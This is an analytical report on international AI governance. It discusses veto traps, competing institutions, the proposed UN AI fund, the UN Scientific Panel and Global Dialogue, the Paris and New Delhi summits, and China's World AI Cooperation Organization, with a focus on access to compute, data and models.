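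A unanimity rule is fairly harmless for a first agreement, because a government that expects to lose can refuse to join and everyone carries on as before. But if members already have a common policy and can't easily leave, a failure to agree keeps that policy in force. One government that still benefits from the policy can then block any change, however badly the policy works for the rest.

Scharpf's main European example is farm policy. France wanted to sell its food across the Community, and Germany wanted high prices for its own farmers. They compromised on a common market with guaranteed prices far above world levels. Farmers produced more than people would buy, and the Community had to buy the surplus. The cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting unit) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Governments made modest changes that year only because the money was running out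 and raising more also required unanimity.

Members could in principle pay the losers to accept a reform. Scharpf argues that this fails if the loss is hard to price, such as a loss of sovereignty, or if the losses are certain and the benefits vague. Inspections of data centres could run into both problems. The trap is also hard to escape because governments are much readier to compromise on policy than to give up their vetoes.

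The trap is mostly a future danger for AI. Existing AI bodies have few binding common policies, so when talks fail, each government keeps its own rules. The trap would matter more if states had already agreed on, say, fixed shares in a joint computing centre, because a state with a generous share could then block any revision for as long as the centre operated.

### Founding a rival body

A group of states that can't change an institution from within may go around it. In Morse and Keohane's account, the group first needs an alternative, either another body it can use or the resources to found one. If it has neither, the institution stays as it is. If it has an alternative and credibly threatens to use it, the institution will normally adapt to keep its authority, and no rival is necessary. A rival becomes possible if the institution doesn't believe the threat, or if a veto player blocks the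 change anyway. Founding a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones is called competitive regime creation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made the first of these mistakes with vaccines. In 1990 several organisations set up the Children's Vaccine Initiative to coordinate vaccine development from research to delivery. The WHO resisted the initiative, then absorbed it and prioritised its own programmes. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank in the late 1990s, the WHO shut it down. In 2000 the critics founded a separate vaccine alliance, GAVI, with backing from the Gates Foundation. Morse and Keohane conclude that the WHO had misjudged how serious the challenge was. The WHO became a partner in GAVI but lost much of its authority over vaccines.

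Vetoes in one body can lead to the creation of another, which can restart stalled work, as GAVI did. But the old body usually survives, so later negotiators have one more place to look for better terms, which can encourage them to hold out. In the illustration above, recipients who set up their own body may become more confident that its terms will prevail. If suppliers don't become less confident, p + q rises and a deal gets harder to reach.

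### The case for overlap

Defenders of overlapping institutions think critics should compare them with the best single institution that governments would actually accept, as Keohane and Victor (2010) do in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They thought an effective comprehensive climate regime was unlikely, while narrower institutions were already making progress on parts of the problem. In the published version, they point out that governments differ widely in how much they are willing and able to do. A single agreement has to suit all of them, whereas willing governments can commit to more in separate agreements.

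Separate agreements are also easier to revise, which matters if nobody yet knows what works. Sabel and Victor praised the 2015 Paris climate conference for breaking one big problem into smaller ones, so that small groups of countries could work on them without waiting for everyone to sign the same text. Other countries can copy an experiment that works, and a failure harms only the few that tried it. A few states could test a scheme for sharing computing time this way. Patrick (2021), in *New Multilateralism*, also says informal coalitions are fast and flexible, but warns that they encourage forum shopping and weaken important organisations.

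Overlap can also let states bypass a veto. Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels to promote renewable energy properly. In 2009 they and other states founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, although the United States and the older agency's secretariat opposed it. Morse and Keohane report that 75 states signed at the founding conference and that well over 100, including the United States, had signed by January 2013. The older agency became more positive about renewables. The 1997 treaty against landmines began similarly, after governments failed to get stricter rules through an existing weapons convention. It entered into force in less than two years.

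The landmine treaty also shows what willing states can do on their own. The United States, China and Russia opposed it, but the countries that joined could still give up their own mines. Countries that want chips, by contrast, still need somebody to sell them, even if they pool their money and share the computing capacity they have. A group of willing states can therefore do much more if it includes a supplier.

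A rival institution may even bring the two sides of a dispute together. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding one reduces cooperation at first, but that taking on this burden shows the dissatisfied states are serious, which gives the other side a reason to accommodate them. This fits Fearon's account of uncertainty, because founding a body shows resolve that states would otherwise have to show through a long wait. In the illustration, if a new recipient-led body convinces suppliers that forum A has only an even chance of prevailing, while recipients remain 80% confident in B, waiting is now worth 98.1 in total and a deal is possible again.

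Outside pressure changed even the UN Security Council. For years it made only minor changes to its terrorism sanctions, despite complaints that people had no fair way to challenge being listed. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that applied the sanctions to a Saudi citizen, Yassin Kadi. The Council created an ombudsperson the following year and gave the post more power in 2011. Morse and Keohane credit the court with forcing the change. European states could not easily carry out the sanctions without the court's approval, so a critic without that leverage would probably have achieved less.

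In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner considered whether competition might also make organisations perform better, because they would fear losing members to a rival. Peters (2017) thinks it is time to stop worrying about the fragmentation of international law, because courts and other bodies have developed techniques for coordinating its different areas. Those techniques are less useful for AI, where most of the texts aren't binding.

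Keohane and Victor's defence of overlapping institutions is conditional. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, a set of institutions has to be coherent, effective and accountable, among other things, and the climate arrangements did not yet meet that standard. In a 2010 lecture, Keohane said an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but overlapping institutions were the best available in the politics of the time. Their argument is therefore strongest where a single body has no realistic chance of success. If states could agree on a single body, or at least on which body goes first, the flexibility of overlapping institutions would have to be worth the extra delay.

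### What researchers have measured

Direct evidence on whether overlap lengthens negotiations is scarce, partly because researchers tend to study talks that took place. Fearon points out that states probably start serious talks only if they think they could enforce the result. Researchers will therefore find many quarrels over terms and few over cheating, even if fear of cheating prevented many other negotiations from starting. His war-of-attrition model has some support from outside diplomacy, since such models tend to fit data on labour strikes better than models with a steady exchange of offers.

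Pratt (2018) argues in *Race to the Bottom?* that the effect of overlap on how much international institutions change their members' policies depends on how different the institutions are. If they are close substitutes, states can pick the least demanding one, and overlap generally reduces policy change. That is a bad sign for AI, because Geith and his colleagues found a weak division of labour among its institutions. Pratt's argument also suggests that giving each body a distinct job could help, even if none outranked the others.

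A statistical study by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, which Drezner reports, found that human-rights provisions in American and European trade agreements had a more significant effect on how governments behaved than UN human-rights treaties did. Both sides of the debate can use this result. Overlap let the United States and the EU move human rights into a more effective setting, where they could offer or withhold trade benefits, but it also let them choose which rights to push for. The study measured the effect of existing agreements, so it can't show whether having two routes made an agreement harder to reach.

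Laboratory experiments have tested some of these mechanisms more directly, though not with overlapping institutions. Tingley studied bargaining in which one side may become stronger later and can't credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. The more likely the parties were to meet again, the more likely they were to end up in a conflict that left them worse off overall. Like Fearon's model, this contradicts the idea that a longer future always helps, but here the cause is that the side expecting to become weaker has reason to fight now instead of accepting a deal its opponent may later reopen. A government that expects its rival to pull ahead in AI could reason similarly, and an agreed ranking of forums wouldn't reassure it.

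*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020) surveys experiments in which participants help choose the rules they will play under. Laboratories remove many of the outside influences that complicate real diplomacy, but even there, success may depend on the group, the type of institution, how the group adopts it and the problem it has to solve. Choosing rules for one group is also simpler than choosing between several international bodies when none outranks the others.

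In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, Drezner (2009) reviewed a set of studies on overlapping institutions and concluded that the effects on states' strategies, especially those of powerful states, were still open to debate. He had been less cautious in 2007, when he argued that more institutions would give powerful states more power.

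## What have talks at the UN and the AI summits produced?

Since 2024 the UN's members have adopted a compact on digital cooperation, founded a scientific panel on AI and started an annual conference on how to govern it. Governments have also signed declarations at separate AI summits. None of this has changed which countries get chips, data or models, so access remains deadlocked. The proposal that has come closest to changing it is a global fund to pay for compute, data and skills in poorer countries. The UN has discussed the fund since 2024, but governments have neither rejected it nor set it up.

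### The proposed global fund

The idea for the fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023. They served in a personal capacity, so they could recommend things their governments had not agreed to. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 2024), came out in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund would collect donations from public and private groups and spend them mainly on countries with fewer resources. The experts wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every region would have countries able to adapt models to local needs.

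They also proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments took up all three ideas in the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month. They decided to create the panel and the dialogue, but for the fund they asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and submit them within the following year, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. This wording did not commit anyone to creating a fund. The word "voluntary" also meant that the money would not come from the compulsory dues that pay for the UN's regular budget.

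Guterres submitted his options in July 2025, in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0 countries, which have unreliable electricity and internet, very little compute and few experts, to tier 4 countries, which train their own large models. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has some basic compute, usually in universities or government institutions, and is trying out AI in areas such as health and farming.

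Guterres counted 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. He didn't propose dividing the fund equally among them, but an equal share would be between $11 million and $33 million. Even the smaller amount would easily cover the eight chips that the health ministry needs for its Amharic model, with money left for data and training, but it is about 1% of the projected cost of the leading training run of 2026. The fund could therefore help countries run and adapt existing models, and Guterres recommended open-source and shared models for this.

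Raising the money is harder than spending it. Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide most of it, and he suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. His precedent was a charge on airline tickets that funds Unitaid, a global health agency. Since 2006, that charge has taken nearly two decades to raise just over $2.5 billion, which is what the AI fund might need at the start. He also considered bonds like those that helped GAVI, the vaccine alliance, spend donors' money before it arrived. Those bonds worked because donor countries had made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years.

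Guterres also warned that funds could duplicate each other's work and compete, and he proposed a platform where funders could coordinate. An African AI summit had resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, and others were being announced, several without a clear source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. Tech Policy Press' commentary *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* called for safeguards against conflicts of interest in any such fund. The likely donors include companies that sell cloud computing, and they might prefer grants that the recipients then spend on their services.

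After submitting the paper, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations with governments and potential funders, according to a United Nations transcript. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). But on 6 July the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said it was too early to discuss figures. Donmez (2026), reporting for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes her as saying that the fund would not be set up until September and would move into the Assembly's 81st session, which began that month. Later in July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting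 The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something he "has called for". The Assembly still has time to act before the session ends in September 2027.

No government appears to have publicly opposed the fund itself. The United States has objected strongly to the panel and the dialogue, but a government that dislikes a voluntary fund can simply not contribute. Even governments that like the idea have a reason to wait and see how much others give. Funding can therefore deadlock without a veto or a dispute between forums.

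### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The General Assembly set up the other two bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. Their rules are in *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
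| Who selects them | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints it | All member states may attend |
| How often it reports or meets | One report a year, with up to two updates to the Assembly | Once a year, for up to two days |
| What it produces | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research | A summary written by two co-chairs |
| How long it lasts | Members serve until February 2029 | Meetings fixed for 2026 and 2027, after which the Assembly may decide on renewal |

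The resolution contains no voting rule for the Panel or the Dialogue. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The Dialogue's co-chairs write its summary themselves, so governments cannot veto its wording, but they do not have to act on it either. The 2027 co-chairs must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, as an input to a review of the Compact. Governments will have more reason to hold out over those understandings, because that text is supposed to be a joint one.

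Both bodies may deal only with civilian AI. Delegates to the Dialogue can discuss building up high-performance computing in developing countries, which the resolution mentions. But governments that restrict chip exports usually cite military risk, which is outside the mandate. Guterres acknowledged the difficulty in Geneva, where he said that the same models and chips had "moved into the battlefield". A buyer that wanted to offer security guarantees in return for chips would have to negotiate the guarantees elsewhere. Benvenisti and Downs describe this drawback of bodies with narrow mandates.

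In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of 40 experts for the Panel, which included two Americans. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it had serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia. The other 72 members cast no recorded vote.

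The vote went ahead because no state has a veto in the General Assembly, and the Panel needs nothing from the United States to write a report. A vote to share chips, even with an equally large majority, would produce only a recommendation.

Developing countries had other priorities for the two bodies, including capacity-building. They negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77, usually alongside China, and in August 2025 they said that the "considerable flexibility" they had shown did not mean they were giving up on capacity-building. China asked the Panel to treat it as a core issue, having already led a non-binding Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says China worked with the Group of 77 during the Compact negotiations to promote sovereignty and non-interference. Those principles protect a government's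 control over AI at home, but they don't oblige anyone to supply that government with compute.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of its co-chairs, said at the time that it had attracted representatives from 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants. The later official count is 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

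More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the talks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The Panel presented its first report there. It put the American and Chinese shares of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and 15%, which matches the older, incomplete count of known clusters. The Panel also found that the AI divide comes from unequal ability to influence how the technology develops, as well as from unequal access to it. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because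 they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments that wanted the Panel to say who should share compute with whom will therefore have to settle that themselves.

The best-known idea from the meeting is a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing AI initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expresses the hope that this would help weaker countries strengthen their collective position, make technical systems more compatible and develop shared safety baselines, but concedes that it cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China. In the earlier example of two forums, linking them might bring their likely terms closer together, but it would not rank the forums or change either side's outside option.

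The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries build capacity and don't merely gain access.
- Gaps in compute, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
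- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four specifies a donor, a sum or a date. The delegates had no power to settle these anyway, because the General Assembly had created the Dialogue as a platform for discussion.

At a Brookings meeting two weeks after the Dialogue in Geneva, several participants described the Dialogue as a partial success, and more than one called it the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

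### New York, September 2026

AI then came up in 128 of 194 annual speeches at the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

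The American position was the clearest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States was committed to diplomacy on new technology, but that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He also cited President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* had interpreted earlier remarks by Kratsios to mean that the administration was resolved to minimise the role of international bodies, although it also wants to counter Chinese influence within them. These two aims are hard to reconcile, because American absence from these bodies leaves China more room to influence them.

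China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. He called for more open-source technology and international cooperation on regulation. 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*, a Bulgarian report on the same speech, adds that he defended each state's right to choose its own AI products. That right is most useful to a country with at least two willing suppliers, and it suits a Chinese exporter that wants customers to be free to buy from it. No account of the speech includes an offer of a specific amount of compute.

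Developing countries asked for influence over the rules as well as for technology. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that poorly governed AI could leave them dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's speech to the Assembly, in which he dismissed warnings about AI as vastly overblown.

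The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also addressed the Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and faster reporting of AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to evaluate frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These proposals would not themselves give anyone access to chips, data or models, but they could affect access later, because a supplier that can check how a customer uses a model has less reason to refuse the customer.

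The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting, and AI was on the agenda, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. The deal covered a limited problem that worried both rivals, and they made it outside the universal bodies that other governments were asking them to use.

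### The AI summits

The AI summits began in 2023 as a process separate from the UN talks, with a different host each time and no permanent secretariat. The first two, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, were mainly about safety. Access became more prominent in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later.

In Paris, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its first listed priority was making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The signatories promised no specific amount of compute and did not require any developer to share a model. The funding announced around the summit was separate from the statement. France, several foundations and some companies launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. The European Union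 announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment within Europe.

The New Delhi declaration drew wider support, from 86 countries and two international organisations. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China. The declaration was also more direct about access. In it, governments took note of a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which is meant to promote access to basic AI resources. But the charter is voluntary and non-binding, so countries can't use it to demand chips.

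| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text on access | Wider access to AI as a priority | Voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Support | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |
| Binding supply of chips or models | None | None |
| Money | $400 million for Current AI, outside the statement | A $3 billion target for the UN fund, which Guterres announced in his own speech |

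India won over the main supplier of AI chips between the two summits. This was a diplomatic success, but it didn't change what the supplier had to do, which fits Fearon's account of vague agreements. Enforcement is unlikely because the summits change hosts, so nobody is responsible for checking a year later whether the signatories kept their promises.

### Are these talking shops?

Critics can point out that two years of meetings have produced summaries, declarations and dates for further meetings. Defenders usually reply that agreement had to start somewhere. The United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN's work, argues that the Compact proves consensus on AI is possible even in the current political climate. Many delegations were seriously engaging with AI for the first time in 2024, and informal briefings let diplomats ask basic questions without political risk. The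 Compact also led to working institutions, as the panel and dialogue that governments promised were both operating within two years.

This reply is right about procedure, but the Compact is weaker evidence about access. States agreed to create two bodies that can only report and discuss, and asked for a study of the one proposal that needed large sums of money. They reached consensus most easily on measures that required the least from suppliers. Even that consensus did not hold completely, since the United States let the Panel be created without a vote in August 2025 but voted against appointing its members six months later.

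The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. Baerbock said in Geneva that countries needn't wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI. Willing governments can do that on their own territory, but sharing chips would still require a supplier.

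The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek the common understandings that the first meeting didn't attempt. If governments agree on who should pay into the fund, or on what a country must do to receive shared compute, the slow start will look worthwhile. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

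## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization change?

While the UN talks continued, China set up a separate organisation for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Within a year 29 states had signed an agreement to create it, and eight more signed about two weeks later. Countries that want access to AI can achieve more together if a supplier joins them, as China has in WAICO. But the agreement doesn't oblige China or any other member to supply compute, data or model weights.

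### From proposal to signing

Li's proposal came with few details. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was stepping up preparations by June 2026.

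The first 29 states signed on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the other eight. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. These eight states were probably meeting a deadline, since Oybek Khodjaev (2026), an independent analyst, cites a Myanmar minister who told parliament that the signing period ended on 31 July. Other states can still join.

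China calls the first 29 signatories "founding members", but the agreement enters into force only after three states ratify it, and ratification often requires a vote in parliament. In late August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, still wrote of its entry into force as a future event.

### How the organisation would work

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Membership is open to all states, with no test of values or political system, but the Council must approve each application. The Council elects a chairperson and makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and admit states or international organisations as observers.

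Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. No state has a veto, not even China. If nobody abstains, the numbers work out as follows:

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
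| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Magliveras gives lower minimums of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes are needed, and one vote is enough only if the other member present abstains. His worry is still reasonable, because if only three states ratify at first, two governments could settle the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most signatories have joined.

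Majority voting removes the veto but helps less with sharing compute. The other members could outvote China and approve a joint computing centre, but somebody would still have to provide the chips. A member that objected could withdraw on a year's notice.

Members will pay annual contributions, which the Council will set using the contribution classes of the UN's Universal Postal Union. There are ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider how developed a member is and what it can afford. WAICO can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", so it might sell services. A company that wants to sell AI to members could therefore help finance the body that advises them. Critics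 fear the same conflict of interest in the proposed UN fund.

WAICO is independent of the UN, though its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its functions include promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, but the General Assembly has no authority over the Council. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue as an organisation, and that any future UN treaty on AI could draw on WAICO's rules, though he notes that the UN is not discussing such a treaty.

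### What members would share

The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is supposed to build a platform that matches supply with demand among members, help countries develop skills, coordinate technical standards and encourage joint work on open-source AI. According to Magliveras, none of these functions comes with a quantity, a deadline or a duty to supply anyone. Members' only definite obligation is their annual contribution.

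At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. China has also promised to deploy Mazu, its AI system for early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

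| | WAICO agreement | China's own pledges in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Cooperation, no amount | 5,000 training places over five years |
| Compute | A platform to match supply and demand | None |
| Data | None | None |
| Model weights | Encouragement of open-source work | None |
| Finished services | Wider access as a general aim | Mazu in 30 countries, regional application centres |

The training places average 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77 if shared equally. China offered the places to developing countries in general, so a country may not need to join WAICO to get some.

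If the health ministry of Ethiopia, one of WAICO's 29 original signatories, wanted a model in Amharic, WAICO's training could help with the shortage of engineers. The matching platform might introduce the ministry to a company that rents out chips, but the ministry would have to pay and the company could refuse. The ministry could download a Chinese open-weight model even if Ethiopia had not signed.

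Some members want more than this. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to get broader access to advanced models and computing power. China may have little computing power to spare, because its share of the world's total is small and American export controls limit what it can buy. It can offer models and training much more easily.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a more ambitious WAICO, with a jointly run pool of compute, a technology transfer fund paid for by advanced members, and a facility for evaluating frontier models. The Council could set up something similar as a subsidiary body, but members would first have to agree on who contributes the chips and the money. The signed text postpones that agreement, which probably helps explain how China collected 37 signatures so quickly.

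### Who signed and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counts 16 signatories in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It repeats a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but the 37 countries have roughly two-fifths of the world's people.

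The members' share of the AI supply chain is far smaller. No G7 or EU country has signed, and neither has South Korea or Taiwan. Production of the leading chips depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. SESEC notes that most members other than China have limited technological capabilities.

Even China's usual partners are divided. Seven BRICS countries signed (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa), but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not. India had joined Pax Silica in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition for securing supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but his country is not on the list of signatories either.

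Khodjaev compared WAICO's first 29 signatories with the lists for two American-led texts, the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement. Only Kazakhstan was also on an American list. The longer American list has 35 names, so if countries had signed at random, about five of the 29 would have been on it. The small overlap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the other 28 turned down the United States, which publishes no criteria for joining and may never have invited some of them.

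Other bodies overlap more with WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which requires shared democratic values. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Indonesia and South Africa belong to both BRICS and the G20. Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions and have little overlap with the Global Partnership. All three predictions have held so far, but they would hold whether or not WAICO proved useful, so they don't help much in judging what it will do.

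A state can benefit from belonging to several bodies. Kenya, for example, could learn model testing from the safety institutes and also send officials to China for training. The commitments are loose enough that they would rarely conflict. A government that belongs to two bodies also has a say in drafting both sets of standards and can see early if they start to diverge.

WAICO may also help a government bargain, if it can deliver something. Suppose an American supplier and a recipient can make a deal worth 100, and without it the supplier would get 65 and the recipient 20. The recipient might have to settle for 20. If a Chinese offer through WAICO would give the recipient 30, the American supplier has to offer at least that much. If the Chinese offer is worth 40, the supplier and recipient would get a total of 105 without a deal, which is more than the 100 they would share with one, so they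 have no reason to make it. The recipient is still better off, but it now depends on China.

Central Asian governments seem to be keeping both the Chinese and American options open. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office, though Kazakhstan had also signed the American texts. Uzbekistan signed only with China, but five weeks earlier its digital minister had discussed data centres and computing capacity with an American official, according to a single Uzbek news report that Khodjaev cites. Khodjaev argues that joining WAICO gives such countries a voice but no chips and no independent way to check the AI systems they use. He thinks the same is true of the American-led texts, because neither side has set up a body that can inspect AI systems.

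### What is WAICO for?

China presents WAICO as a way to provide public goods. Xi called it a response to the Global South, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". At the launch, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and praised China's open-source models.

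Open weights are the best evidence for the public-goods reading, but Chinese companies were releasing them before WAICO existed, and commercial interest explains much of the practice. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that open models help China win users from American companies that charge premium prices. She also thinks the strategy is financially risky, since a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. If Chinese developers protected their profits by no longer publishing their best weights, WAICO would be tested on whether its members still got access. A shared facility with published rules on who may use it, or a matching platform that lists non-Chinese suppliers on equal terms, would be stronger evidence for the public-goods reading.

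Others expect WAICO to work mainly as a bloc. Guey and colleagues think the evidence best fits "a caucus with an address", in which developing countries agree on a common position and take it to larger forums. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, sees more danger in this. In his contribution to the CEIAS collection, he argues that China can use WAICO to normalise its own approach to AI, including state control of information, by training officials and setting standards. Members could then promote the same approach elsewhere. WAICO's technical work offers a way to do this. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the launch announcement by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions.

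Most WAICO signatories already negotiate alongside China in the Group of 77, so a shared position at the UN would not be enough to confirm this reading. It would be better evidence if members defended, word for word, a text the Council had agreed beforehand, especially if that text departed from what the Group of 77 wanted. If Brazil or Kenya regularly voted against China on AI at the UN, that would count against this reading.

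The third possibility is that WAICO is mostly a new label for aid China already gives country by country. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, calls it "an institutionalized container" for such activities. She expects it to bring China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and openings for Chinese AI. Standards might then spread through the technology countries install, without a formal text. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by pushing for stricter testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into harmful answers than comparable Western ones.

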